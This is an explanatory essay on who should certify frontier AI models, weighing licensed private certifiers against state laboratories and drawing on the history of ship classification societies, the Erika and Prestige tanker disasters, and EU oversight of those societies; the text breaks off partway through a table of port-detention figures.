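# Private classification bodies and state laboratories as models for certifying frontier AI

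## What certifying a frontier AI model means and who could do it

Certification is a formal statement, by someone independent of the maker, that a product or firm meets a standard. Ships, aircraft, vaccines and many medical devices generally cannot enter service without it or something close to it. Comparable arrangements are only now taking shape for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Such an arrangement could bar a developer from releasing a model, or using it in-house, until someone confirms that its risks are acceptable. People who want certification disagree about who should do this.

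*Check Before Launch*, a paper from the US think tank Third Way, names two leading candidates for vetting frontier models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the US Department of Commerce, could do it for the government, or an independent verification organisation (IVO) could do it instead. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an IVO as a licensed, expert-led body that impartially assesses whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety, risk and trustworthiness.

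By mid-2026 the United States arguably already had a rough form of pre-approval. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, the policy analyst Dean Ball describes how a nominally voluntary testing programme came to restrict access to models. The administration revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable over security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. Ball complained that nobody, including officials, seemed to know what a company had to do to win approval.

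### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation

Suppose a developer has finished a new model, and officials worry that it could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

An *evaluation* measures something about the model. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. Building or choosing a set of test problems takes knowledge of the model, testing methods and biological threats. Engineers then run the model on the problems, and someone reads the scores and decides whether the model needs more tests or changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that testers need a copy of the model without its safeguards to put an upper bound on the risk. Even then, the score may mislead. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), three researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group,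 warn that it remains "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

An *audit* checks a company's claims, records and practices against a standard. For example, a developer may say that its filters block dangerous biology questions and that a safety committee saw the test results before launch. An auditor would read the committee's minutes, interview staff, and confirm that the testers examined the version on sale. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs, distinguishes auditing whether a lab kept its word from an "independent crash test" of the product. A developer that had promised very little could pass the audit even if its product failed the crash test. Many writers use "audit" more loosely. Stein and colleagues include exploratory evaluations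 and monitoring, and the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would include evaluation.

*Certification* adds a verdict that others can rely on. StandardsPortal's *Conformity Assessment Approaches* defines it as a third party's attestation that a product, process or person has met specified requirements. *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines the first party as the supplier, the second as the purchaser, and a third party as an independent entity with no interest in their dealings. Under these definitions, a developer can test its own model and declare it safe, but cannot certify it. In the biological case, a certificate might state that a named version, with named safeguards switched on, gives an amateur less help than the standard allows. The certificate is binding when the law forbids releasing the model without it.

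Proposals differ on what a certificate should cover. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding tied to one version of a system in one defined use, with a new review when the developer updates the model. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would oversee the firm instead, arguing that the model is the wrong unit because developers adjust their models' weights almost weekly. Brundage and colleagues also look at the whole organisation, partly because a model can do harm even if it is only used inside the company. A certificate for a firm would resemble a bank's licence more than a car's crash rating, and it would be weaker evidence about any particular model.

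*Accreditation* is a higher body's approval of the certifier, and it does not require examining the model. The accreditor would check whether the certifier employs people who understand pathogens, whether it can guard dangerous information, and whether its lead staff own shares in the developer.

### Four jobs and four ways to divide them

A concern about a model can stop its release only if someone writes the standard, someone tests the model, someone judges the result and someone has the power to block the launch. Stein and colleagues divide the work in almost the same way, into developing an audit, collecting evidence and judging it, but they set enforcement aside. A binding certificate also needs enforcement, because otherwise a developer could ignore the verdict.

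Setting a standard, testing a model against it, judging the result and enforcing the decision are jobs that can easily be separated. A standard might forbid release if the model raises an amateur's chance of completing certain laboratory tasks by more than a fixed margin. Suppose the testers find a rise just under the margin, in a small trial with wide error bars. They have done their work properly, but someone must still decide whether the model passes, and therefore how much uncertainty the public should bear. Setting the margin was already a political choice, and stopping the launch takes legal authority that a testing team does not have.

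Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls for the builder, the tester and the standard-setter to be three separate entities. Kalkar and colleagues divide the work further, proposing separate bodies to set standards, to license and oversee evaluators, to carry out evaluations, and to collect fees and assign work, plus an arbitrator for disputes over access. Most real schemes combine some of these roles. Most proposals for AI follow one of two pure models or one of two mixtures.

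| Arrangement | Writes the standard | Tests | Judges the result | Blocks release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private bodies | State sets outcomes; private bodies often fill in the technical detail | Private body | Private body | Private body, by refusing a certificate that the law requires |
| State laboratory | State | State | State | State |
| Private testing with a state veto | State | Developer or private body | State | State |
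| State regulator that delegates | State | Private body or the firm's own staff, on the regulator's behalf | Largely the delegates | State, at least formally |

Ball's proposal is the best-developed version of the private model. The government would authorise several private bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Developers who opted in would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Under the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's related scheme, "regulatory markets", developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the state licenses. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises both schemes as they stand, but fairly describes their rationale, which is that legislators and agencies understand these systems less well than the labs do and that rules fixed in advance cannot keep up. Brundage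 and colleagues also worry that a government that already regulates AI, enforces the rules and runs national security policy would hold a great deal of control over the technology if it did the auditing too. They still want the state to set minimum requirements for private auditors and punish negligent ones.

The argument for a state laboratory starts from what other dangerous industries do. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, and found public bodies more involved where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, checking a firm's claims was costly, the information was sensitive, and a few firms held most of the market. Public involvement was among the highest in aviation safety and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Accounting and radio devices, with many firms and milder harms, relied much more on private auditors. This evidence is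 only suggestive, because the study ranked a handful of regimes by how they work and did not measure whether they work well. For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend a mixture in which public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals, and private firms under public oversight do most of the rest.

US drug approval combines private testing with a state veto. Companies run the clinical trials, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews the results and decides. Under delegation, the regulator hands over some of the judging as well. In aircraft certification, for example, a manufacturer's own employees can make findings for the regulator. This matters when the evidence is ambiguous, because the person interpreting it may work for the applicant.

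### When the client pays the certifier

Under a client-pays arrangement, the firm that needs the certificate chooses and pays the certifier. A certifier that fails a client risks losing the next contract to a rival that judges the same evidence more leniently. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get the top grade for a bundle of securities from one agency would go to another. This practice, known as certifier shopping, can lower standards even when no one lies.

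Testing a model for biological risk leaves plenty of room for that kind of drift, because the testers must decide how many days to spend trying to defeat the safeguards, how skilled an attacker to imitate, and whether a borderline score is noise. They can usually find a respectable reason to choose the answer that suits the client, and that reason seems more convincing when a launch date is near.

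Paying an auditor's fee whatever the verdict removes only the crudest conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor may still sense that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. Even an evaluator who takes no money from a developer needs the developer's goodwill to see the next model before release, at least while the law gives evaluators no right of access.

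A company can also pay for an evaluation without choosing the evaluator. Drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, but a company that dislikes the agency's decision cannot take its drug to a competing agency. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers must pay into a fund that an independent administrator uses to hire the evaluator. A state laboratory has no client to lose either, but its government may want a national industry to move fast, or may cut the laboratory's budget.

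Defenders of private certification rely on reputation, liability and the threat of losing a licence to keep certifiers' conflict of interest in check. Reputation works when buyers avoid products without a trusted mark and when bad certificates come to light. Both conditions seem doubtful for frontier AI. In *AI Gatekeepers*, the financial-law scholar Langenbucher observes that new firms specialising in AI compliance have little reputation to lose, so certifying generously is a rational business strategy for them.

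Under ordinary liability, a certifier pays for harm that its carelessness allowed. Langenbucher argues against making AI certifiers strictly liable, which would require them to pay even if they had not been careless. Her reasons are that core terms such as "fairness" and "explainability" have no settled definition, that the public expects a certificate to cover far more than the certifier examined, and that fearful certifiers would check excessively. She is writing about compliance with AI law in general, and a narrow test for biological risk might avoid some of these objections. But a small testing firm could not pay for the damage caused by an epidemic. AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer with its own capital at risk would assess the danger.

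The last of the three checks is the certifier's licence. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the licensing body re-examine a random sample of evaluations along with the most consequential ones, suspend new assignments after serious errors, and withdraw the licence if the errors persist. Langenbucher also prefers accreditation and independence rules to strict liability. Licensing is probably the most promising check for AI, but it depends on having an overseer that can recognise a bad evaluation before a disaster exposes it, and on having other certifiers to take over the work. If only two or three firms can do it, a regulator will hesitate to close one.

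### What is unusual about AI

Few companies build frontier models, and this helps the state more than it helps private certifiers. Ball observes that the state can monitor a small number of firms relatively easily without a huge increase in its capacity, and Stein and colleagues think the volume of audits may be low enough for public bodies to handle. A private certifier, however, would depend on a few clients for its income. Under rules elsewhere, an auditor's independence is in doubt when one client supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of its annual fees. Brundage and colleagues concede that a frontier AI auditor might find that limit hard to meet.

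An AI model may also change substantially within a month of being certified, whereas a ship stays much the same in the month after it passes its survey. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that certificates lapse or drop a grade when the system changes materially, but acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a material change.

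The victims of a biological attack would not be the developer's customers, so they could not have protected themselves by choosing a certified product. Ball thinks lawsuits are a poor remedy for this sort of harm, since a general-purpose technology can be misused in endless ways and nobody sues the power company when a criminal uses electricity. Ball may be right, but if a certificate shields the developer from such suits, a careless certifier will have deprived those victims of a legal claim as well as their safety.

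Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the certifier's work, so the public has to take much of the verdict on trust, whether the certifier is a state laboratory or a private firm. Developers already withhold details of their biological threat models in case attackers learn from them, and the test questions and answer keys can be dangerous too. Third Way says classified information may also be relevant to whether a model is safe to release, and wants the intelligence agencies consulted. A state laboratory can obtain such material more easily than a private firm can.

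Most of the experts who could check frontier AI companies work for them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that probably only a few hundred people at nonprofits and government institutes work full-time on frontier safety evaluation. Many other experts hold shares in AI developers. Kalkar and colleagues describe a pool of evaluators that overlaps heavily with the developers' staff, with shared social circles and similar ideas about which risks matter. A state laboratory would recruit from the same pool, often at lower pay.

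### Five questions for the older industries

Other industries have faced these conflicts for much longer, and some of their certifiers have failed badly enough to leave a public record. Asking the same five questions about each case makes it possible to compare the cases with one another and with AI.

1. Who chose the certifier? A firm that can choose can also shop around.
2. Who paid it? The answer may differ from the answer about choice, as drug approval shows.
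3. What did it examine? A certifier may have tested the product itself, a sample that the maker supplied, or only the maker's paperwork.
4. What did it stand to lose by being wrong? Lost clients, damages and a withdrawn licence count only if they were real prospects at the time.
5. What changed after failure? Some reforms replaced the certifier or took away the client's choice, and others added rules while leaving the old incentives in place.

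## How ship classification societies gained authority

A classification society is a private body that writes technical rules for ships, inspects ships against them and records the result as a ship's "class". Lloyd's Register, the oldest, began as a service run by insurers for themselves. An eighteenth-century underwriter, who took on part of a ship's risk in return for a premium, could either inspect the ship in person or rely on second-hand reports that might mislead him. In 1760 underwriters who did business at Lloyd's coffee house in London set up a society to gather information about ships for all of them, and from 1764 it published a register.

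The society's register book recorded details of each ship, including its timber, the yard that built it, its repairs and its guns, according to the University of Oxford's case study *The "A1" Reputation of the Lloyd's Register of Shipping*. The society also graded each ship's hull and equipment. In 1764, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *18th century register books*, a hull received one of the five vowels, from A for the best down to U, and equipment received a G, M or B for good, middling or bad. By 1775 numbers from 1 to 4 had replaced the letters for equipment, so a ship with the best hull and equipment was "A1".

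These were rough judgments. AIM25, a catalogue of London archives, describes the inspectors as nautical men who were not necessarily experts and had no clearly defined standards. But they had little reason to flatter shipowners. Subscriptions to the book paid their wages, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Technical staff of Lloyd's Register*, and the society did not charge for surveys. Most subscribers were underwriters, who would pay if a rotten ship sank. They wanted to keep this knowledge to themselves, and the society fined members who showed the book to outsiders.

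### Two rival registers and the merger of 1834

Control by insurers introduced its own bias. Almost all of the society's eleven committee members were underwriters, and in 1797 they changed the grading so that a ship built in London could stay in the first class for thirteen years, while an identical ship from another British port could stay for only eight. Good maintenance did not extend either limit.

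Angry shipowners and merchants published their own register in 1799. It became known as the Red Book, after its cover, and the underwriters' original as the Green Book. In 1800 the Green Book had 233 subscribers and the Red Book 125. By 1833 those numbers had fallen to 163 and 75, the underwriters had about £1,000 left, and the shipowners were using their own money to keep their book going.

The University of Oxford study concludes that competition made classification less accurate. That conclusion seems stronger than the evidence, which is mostly falling subscriptions and complaints about inconsistent standards between ports and poorly supervised surveyors. The study does not compare either register's grades with which ships later sank. The rivalry also differed from modern certifier shopping, because owners paid neither register for an entry and most ships appeared in both. Still, it casts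 some doubt on Ball's hope that private AI certifiers will compete on technical standards, because subscribers suspected both registers of grading for political reasons and many gave up on both.

In 1834 the two societies merged under the Lloyd's name, with a committee of eight merchants, eight underwriters and eight shipowners. The new society insisted on resurveying existing ships before giving them a full entry, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *19th century Register Books*, and from 1839 it dropped any ship it had not surveyed since the merger.

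In 1835 the economist McCulloch argued that a balanced committee was not enough. He accepted that its members were honest, but doubted that merchants and shipowners would treat their friends' property as strictly as government officers would. He wanted the scheme run by people with no business connections, and surveyors who did not depend on the goodwill of the owners they reported on. He thought the government had a duty to step in if nothing else worked.

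### Owners begin to pay

The merger also began to change who paid. The new society announced in its first register that its surveyors would inspect damaged ships for a charge based on the work involved. Subscriptions alone could hardly have supported the enlarged staff. An ordinary subscription cost three guineas, and London's four main marine insurance companies gave 100 guineas each, so the 721 subscribers of 1834 would have brought in about £2,700. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Lists of Surveyors* shows 13 exclusive surveyors that year, who worked only for the society, and 50 others who could take outside work. At £150 to £200 each, the exclusive surveyors alone would have cost £1,950 to £2,600, and the principal surveyor earned £500.

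It is hard to say when owners' fees overtook subscriptions, because the records of the society's finance committee no longer exist (Wilcox, Phillipson and colleagues, 2025, *The Lloyd's Register Archive*). The change was complete long ago, and De Bruyne's *Tort Law and the Regulation of Classification Societies* treats the shipowner as the customer who pays for certification.

To prevent conflicts of interest, the society threatened to dismiss any surveyor who took a fee or gratuity, and it barred exclusive surveyors from holding an interest in ships they surveyed. It paid them three or four times what a skilled city worker earned. It also separated inspection from classification. Surveyors sent their reports to London, where staff checked them and a classification committee fixed each ship's class, though Wilcox and colleagues think the chairman dealt with most cases. From 1840 another committee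 visited the ports to check on the surveyors.

These precautions were weaker in practice than on paper. The 50 non-exclusive surveyors received a smaller salary plus a percentage of their survey fees, so they had a reason to keep owners coming back. Employment records suggest that the society rarely moved surveyors between ports in its early years, although its own histories say that it regularly moved exclusive surveyors so that they would not grow too close to local shipbuilders. *Local knowledge, global change* (Jones, 2023) reports that the vast majority of the surveyors hired in the 1830s spent their whole surveying career in one port, and that many already lived there. John Oakshott surveyed ships at Portsmouth while running a coal business. John Brunton, appointed at Sunderland in 1834, was a local shipbuilder who had almost gone bankrupt the year before.

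### From insurers' grade to public certificate

Classification first gained authority through insurers. After the merger the society published detailed rules for building wooden ships, based on an analysis of which ships had lasted and which had sunk. (A certifier of frontier AI would have far fewer failures to learn from.) Owners who followed the rules got lower premiums and fewer inspections. The society labelled ships that didn't follow them "experimental", which alarmed insurers. It issued 271 certificates in 1837 and 1,206 in 1842. No general law required owners to have their ships classed, but going without became expensive. Today hull insurers, buyers, cargo owners and charterers rely on class, as De Bruyne describes, and banks that lend against a ship usually insist on it.

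Lloyd's Register relied on past experience, which made it slow to accept new materials. After protests at this caution, Liverpool underwriters started a rival register for iron ships in 1862. In 1863 Lloyd's Register declined to class a proposed steel ship because its surveyors thought the metal brittle and untrustworthy, and it did not begin classing steel hulls until 1867. It absorbed the Liverpool register in 1885.

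The British state began to adopt the society's standards in the 1860s. In 1862 the society decided to class only ships with tested chain cables, and opened a testing works. Two years later Parliament made testing to the society's specifications compulsory. Less scrupulous testers soon appeared, since the law now guaranteed them customers. In 1871 the government ended this damaging competition by amending the law and asking the society to do all the testing, which gave a private body a monopoly. The Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for merchant shipping, did not trust anyone else to be impartial.

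Overloading could sink even an A1 ship, so the society had a load line rule that a ship should float with three inches of hull above the water for every foot of depth in its hold. A ship with a hold twenty feet deep needed five feet. In 1874 the society made the rule compulsory for the ships it classed. The owners of one steamer sued after the society suspended their ship's class, and lost in 1878. The judge held that the society's chief duty was "not to shipowners, but to the public" who relied on its classification.

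In the mid-1880s an official committee drew up load-line tables, and the Board of Trade, in its *Instructions to Surveyors*, told its port staff to accept a Lloyd's Register certificate as proof that a ship's mark matched the tables. The Board would no longer assign load lines to ships classed by the society. It expected this to relieve its staff of much of their responsibility for loading, but it kept the power to detain overloaded ships. In 1890 Parliament wrote the load line into law and made Lloyd's Register one of three bodies that could carry out load-line surveys. Many foreign governments also came to exempt ships classed by the society from their own inspections.

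International treaties later spread this arrangement around the world. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the flag state, the country in which a ship is registered, responsible for the ship's safety. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea sets minimum standards for the construction, equipment and operation of ships. Flag states often have less technical knowledge than classification societies, so they authorise the societies to survey ships and issue treaty certificates on their behalf. A society doing this work is called a "recognized organization".

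De Bruyne distinguishes this public role from the societies' private role of classing ships under contract with an owner or shipyard, which can be voluntary. The treaty certificates are compulsory, and the treaty standards also require ships to have class from a recognized organization. An owner can therefore choose and pay the company that exercises the state's authority over the ship, as long as the flag state recognizes that company. De Bruyne argues that this double role makes lawsuits less effective at deterring carelessness by the societies.

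### A ship's life in class

Before construction, the society's engineers check the drawings for the hull and machinery against its rules and ask for changes where the design falls short. A surveyor then inspects materials and workmanship at the shipyard and watches the trials. Under Lloyd's Register's 1899 instructions, only the committee in London could approve a departure from the rules. A surveyor who disagreed with a builder had to take the dispute to the port's principal surveyor and then, if necessary, to the committee.

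A ship that passes receives a class certificate, and keeping it normally requires surveys on a five-year cycle. Surveyors visit every year, with a more thorough survey around the middle of the cycle and the most thorough at the end, when they examine the inside of tanks and measure how much steel has been lost to corrosion. They also inspect the ship's bottom, usually in dry dock. They examine older ships more closely. Lloyd's Register was already adjusting the interval to the risk in 1863, when it required a special survey every four years for iron ships in its best class and every three or two years for those in lower classes.

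Surveyors often find defects that need repair but need not stop the ship from sailing. They can then impose a condition of class, which *PR1A* (2021), from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), defines as a requirement for specific measures, repairs or surveys within a set time. Most of the large societies belong to IACS. Under its *Procedure for Suspension and Reinstatement or Withdrawal of Class* (2019), if an owner misses a survey or lets a condition go overdue, the society can suspend the ship's class and eventually withdraw it, notifying the flag state. This is a severe penalty, because a ship without class may lose its insurance and its treaty certificates, though the society also loses a client.

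Software is now making this system harder to apply. *Who Rules the Future?* (Fuhrmann, 2026) observes that class rules developed around steel structures and machinery that engineers could test against known criteria, whereas AI systems that steer a ship behave probabilistically. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) runs such control systems in simulation before a vessel goes to sea. Societies are also becoming more involved in design. The head of the Korean Register says it is changing from a "technical gatekeeper" to a "proactive technical partner". This may well produce better ships, but a society will find it harder to reject a design it has helped to shape.

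### Safeguards against leniency

Some societies have no shareholders who could profit from lenient surveys. Lloyd's Register, for example, belongs to a charity, the Lloyd's Register Foundation. But the company still needs fees to pay its staff, so losing a client hurts it much as it would hurt any other business. Other societies do have shareholders, such as Bureau Veritas, the large French society, which floated on the Paris stock exchange in 2007.

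Mixed committees give a say to people who lose money when ships sink. Insurers can argue against a rule that suits owners, and the shipowners on the 1834 committee could argue against arbitrary grades like those of 1797. But sailors, passengers and coastal towns had no seats. Technical progress also made it harder to exclude the regulated industry. Wilcox and colleagues describe how Lloyd's Register set up a technical committee in 1891 to consider rule changes and added representatives of shipbuilding and engineering firms. These firms presumably knew the new technology best, and they would also have to build to the rules the committee recommended.

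IACS tries to stop competition from lowering standards by setting common minimum requirements. Its members can compete on price and service but are not supposed to offer weaker hull rules. The requirements do not bind non-members, so an owner can still look for a laxer society if the flag state and insurers will accept it. Common rules also don't guarantee that surveyors apply them strictly. The tankers Erika and Prestige were both classed by IACS members when they broke up.

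The association's transfer rules deal directly with certifier shopping. Suppose a surveyor orders an owner to replace corroded steel, and the owner lets the deadline pass and applies to another society. According to the Polish Register of Shipping, which applies the same rule, the new society may accept the ship only after the owner has dealt with the overdue work as the old society specified. The old society must receive notice of the owner's request within two working days, according to ABS's *Gathering Vessel Information*. ABS's *Transfer of Class* explains that ABS then obtains the ship's survey status, conditions of class and history from the old society. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, recommends a similar rule to flag states for transfers between any recognized organizations in its *Guidelines for Administrations to Ensure the Adequacy of Transfer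 of Class-Related Matters*.

The rule's weak point is its definition of "overdue", which IACS assesses on the date when the old society receives the request for the ship's survey status. An owner who expects an expensive survey next year can apply to leave now, with nothing overdue. The new society will do its own entry survey, but its surveyors will be examining a ship that their employer has just won from a competitor. The rule also does not address a surveyor who, knowing that the owner could leave, decides that the steel will last until the next survey and imposes no condition.

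## Losses at sea: Erika, Prestige and the unclassed submersible Titan

The tankers Erika and Prestige broke up off western Europe in 1999 and 2002, each less than six months after passing a survey by a leading classification society. French courts convicted the Erika's classification society of a crime, while the Prestige's defeated a billion-dollar lawsuit in the United States.

### The Erika

The Erika was a 24-year-old Maltese-flagged tanker. It was carrying 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil when its structure failed in bad weather in the Bay of Biscay on 11 December 1999, according to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments. It sank the next day about 30 nautical miles off Brittany, and the oil fouled several hundred kilometres of coast. Experts appointed by the French courts blamed severe corrosion inside the No. 2 ballast tanks, according to ITIC's *ERIKA*, an insurer's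 account of the case.

A Maltese company owned the Erika and a Bahamian one operated it commercially. A third, Panship, hired the crew and was responsible for both maintaining the ship and obtaining its certificates. The Italian classification society RINA took over the ship from Bureau Veritas in 1998. RINA classed it for the owner and also issued safety certificates on Malta's behalf.

De Bruyne notes that RINA renewed the Erika's class certificate in November 1999, weeks before the ship sank. The renewal apparently ran for no more than two months. Someone at RINA may have had doubts about the steel, but a ship can load the same cargo with two months of class left as with five years.

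France prosecuted RINA for pollution, along with the oil company Total, which had chartered the ship, and the heads of the owning and managing companies. The Paris trial court convicted all four in 2008. It held that RINA had been careless in renewing the certificate after an inspection that fell short of professional standards. An appeal court upheld the convictions in 2010, and the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, upheld them in a final ruling in September 2012.

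Compensation was harder to settle, because an international convention on oil spills directs most claims to the shipowner and caps them. The trial court held that the convention protected none of the defendants. The appeal court held that it did protect Total, but the Cour de cassation disagreed, ruling that a company loses this protection if it caused the damage recklessly, knowing that damage would probably result. RINA remained civilly liable throughout. The courts awarded €203.8 million. IOPC Funds (2019), which administers international compensation for oil spills, breaks this down into €165.4 million for material damage, €34.1 million for moral damage and €4.3 million for purely ecological harm. Before the final ruling, Total had already paid €171 million in compensation and RINA €30 million.

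Total had its own procedure, called vetting, for checking ships before it chartered them. The judges found that a proper vetting would have revealed both the short certificate and the ship's unfitness for Atlantic storms. The Maritime Executive (2011) reported that Total, in its defence, blamed the owners and RINA for the certificate of good health. Total seems to have relied on RINA's certificate instead of carrying out a check that its own rules required.

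### The Prestige

ABS, a not-for-profit company, classed the Prestige for its whole working life, from its launch in 1976. Judge Livingston (2012) describes the surveys in detail in *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping*, beginning with the aftermath of the Erika.

In February 2000 ABS called on the leading societies to adopt stricter rules for old tankers "immediately". Surveyors would inspect ballast tanks every year once a ship was more than fifteen years old. Older ships would also need two surveyors at major surveys and a computer analysis of where the hull was likely to crack or corrode. The other societies rejected some of the proposals, weakened others and phased in the rest. ABS adopted none of them on its own. It also announced a review of its records on 900 ships more than twenty years old, but never carried it out in any meaningful way.

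The Prestige had its last five-yearly survey in Guangzhou, China, in April and May 2001. Only one surveyor was present at a time, as the two-surveyor rule did not take effect until 1 July. ABS's headquarters in Houston renewed the class certificate for another five years after seeing a summary of the steel-thickness measurements, before the full report arrived.

That October an ABS inquiry into the failure of another tanker, the Castor, concluded that surveyors should annually inspect tanks that carried either cargo or ballast on certain older ships. ABS had not changed the rule by May 2002, when a surveyor in the United Arab Emirates passed the Prestige without inspecting the tank where the hull would fail.

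The hull of the Prestige failed on 13 November. Spain refused the ship shelter and ordered it out to sea, according to ITIC's *PRESTIGE*. That makes it harder to blame the surveyors alone. The ship sank six days later, 140 miles from the coast. It spilled about 63,000 tons of oil, according to gCaptain's *ABS Cleared in ‘Prestige’ Liability Suit* (2012).

Spain sued ABS in New York for more than $1 billion. The trial court dismissed the case in 2008 because it read the oil-spill convention as requiring Spain to sue in Spanish courts, but an appeal court revived it the next year. In 2010 the trial judge ruled that ABS owed Spain no duty (Swain, 2010, *Reino De Espana v. Bureau of Shipping, et al*). In 2012 the appeal court, in an opinion by Livingston, left that question open and held that even if ABS did owe a duty, Spain had too little evidence of a reckless breach.

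Spain had made its own case harder to win. It conceded that classification societies should not be liable for ordinary carelessness, so it had to prove recklessness. Because it also wanted American law to apply, it had to argue that ABS's managers in the United States were at fault. It could therefore make little use of the survey in the Emirates, or of a dispute in 2000 in which, according to Spain, supervisors in Dubai failed to back a surveyor against the ship's operators.

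Spain's other evidence was also insufficient. Computer analysis had found weak points in two tankers built to the same plans as the Prestige, and ABS had not told the Prestige's surveyors. But ABS's chief surveyor testified that sister ships age differently depending on their cargoes and routes, and Spain did not show that the three ships had similar histories. Spain also said that the Prestige's captain had faxed a warning of serious structural problems three months before the loss. The fax was addressed to a consulting subsidiary, and Spain could not show that anyone at ABS itself had seen it.

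The ruling does not settle whether the surveys were any good, but its treatment of industry custom is worrying. The court counted it strongly in ABS's favour that no classification society then used the computer analysis when surveying ships already in service. So a society that waits for its competitors is safer in court, and presumably keeps more clients, than one that tightens its rules alone. In this case, the need to agree on common rules seems to have delayed changes that one society had called urgent.

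### What a society risks by being wrong

English and Dutch judges have protected classification societies more than French judges have. In 1986 the cargo ship Nicholas H developed cracks in its hull and anchored off Puerto Rico. A surveyor for the Japanese society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai first called for permanent repairs, then let the ship sail with temporary ones, and it sank within days. The House of Lords ruled in 1995 that the society owed the cargo's owners no duty of care.

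According to De Bruyne, Lord Steyn, writing for the majority, rejected a duty of care partly because he saw classification societies as non-profit bodies working for the collective welfare. He also feared that a duty would extend to every kind of survey, bring more claims and add a layer of insurance. The first reason fits listed companies such as Bureau Veritas poorly. The concern about insurance is stronger, since cargo owners can insure themselves. De Bruyne thinks English courts would be more willing to find a duty if people had died or been injured.

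The Dutch Supreme Court ruled similarly in 2004 on the Linda, a vessel that capsized a year after certification because its bottom plating had corroded. The vessel damaged a dredging installation, and the installation's owner sued the society. The court agreed that the society had to survey carefully, but held that the safety rules existed to protect the public at large and not this owner's finances. On that reasoning, the public purpose of a certificate prevents outsiders from suing over their financial losses.

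A classification society working for a flag state may also claim to share that state's immunity, since courts generally cannot try a foreign state for its public acts. The International Maritime Organization's model contract gives societies the same legal defences as the state they act for.

RINA, the classification society that had certified the Erika, claimed sovereign immunity. The trial court rejected the claim because RINA had inspected the ship in the owner's interest. The appeal court thought that certifying the ship for Malta was a public act, and seemed willing to extend immunity to ordinary classification work as well. But it held that RINA had given up its immunity by taking part in the trial.

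RINA had more success in the case of the Al-Salam Boccaccio 98, a ferry that sank in the Red Sea in 2006 after a fire on its car deck, killing about 1,000 people. Victims' families sought $132 million from RINA in Genoa. In 2012 the Genoa court granted RINA immunity for all its work on the ferry, reasoning that the line between private classification and public certification was arbitrary because a ship must be classed to sail.

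The EU Court of Justice took a narrower view in May 2020, in another claim over the same ferry. It held that a society does not exercise public powers merely because a state has delegated certification to it. RINA had checked the ship against rules set by others, under a commercial contract with the owner. National courts could therefore hear such claims unless they found that the society had used public powers. According to the CML CMI Database, the Cour de cassation held in France's own suit over the Prestige that immunity can cover statutory certificates but not classification, so ABS could not use it to block the claim.

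These rulings only allow a case to begin, and the victims must still prove fault. A private body that certified AI models on a government's behalf might try the same defence against foreign victims, so any law that creates such bodies should specify whether they can use it.

### Recognition, inspections and fines in the EU

After the Erika and the Prestige sank, the EU tightened its supervision of classification societies. Under Regulation 391/2009, member states can delegate statutory work only to societies that the European Commission has recognised. The Commission assesses each one at least every two years, helped by inspectors from the European Maritime Safety Agency, which the EU created after the Erika disaster. The Commission can fine a society up to 5 per cent of its average annual turnover from the regulated work, and can withdraw its recognition.

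The regulation also excludes societies that shipowners or shipbuilders control, and those that depend substantially on a single company for their revenue. An AI certifier with three or four clients might well be excluded for depending too much on one of them.

Directive 2009/15 lets a state recover compensation from a classification society when a court holds the state liable for harm the society caused. The society's liability is unlimited for deliberate wrongdoing and gross negligence. For lesser faults, a state may cap it at €4 million for death or injury and €2 million for property damage. The property cap is about a hundredth of the Erika award. De Bruyne criticizes the directive for not defining "reckless" or "gross negligence" and for not covering what societies owe to third parties in their private work.

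Shipowners still choose and pay their classification society. De Bruyne mentions two more radical ideas, making flag states pay for statutory work or making each society choose between its public and private roles. But he doubts that clients' money necessarily corrupts the largest societies. Bureau Veritas had revenue of €4.55 billion from several industries in 2016, so no single shipowner could put much pressure on it. A local office that depends on a few fleets may be easier to pressure.

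### What port detentions reveal

A port state can inspect a ship that has a valid certificate and detain it if it is unsafe. European countries and Canada coordinate these inspections under an agreement called the Paris MoU. In 2025 their officers carried out 16,474 inspections, found deficiencies in 9,879 of them and detained ships 688 times, according to Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026). The detention rate was 4.18 per cent, well above its level before the pandemic.

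The Paris MoU also publishes the number of detentions in which inspectors held the ship's classification society responsible for a serious defect. The table gives the 2023 to 2025 figures for six large societies and three with poor records.

| Society | Inspections | Detentions linked to the society | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% |
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% |
| Lloyd's Register | 11,729 | 25 | 0.21% |
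| Bureau Veritas | 12,261 | 31 | 0.25% |
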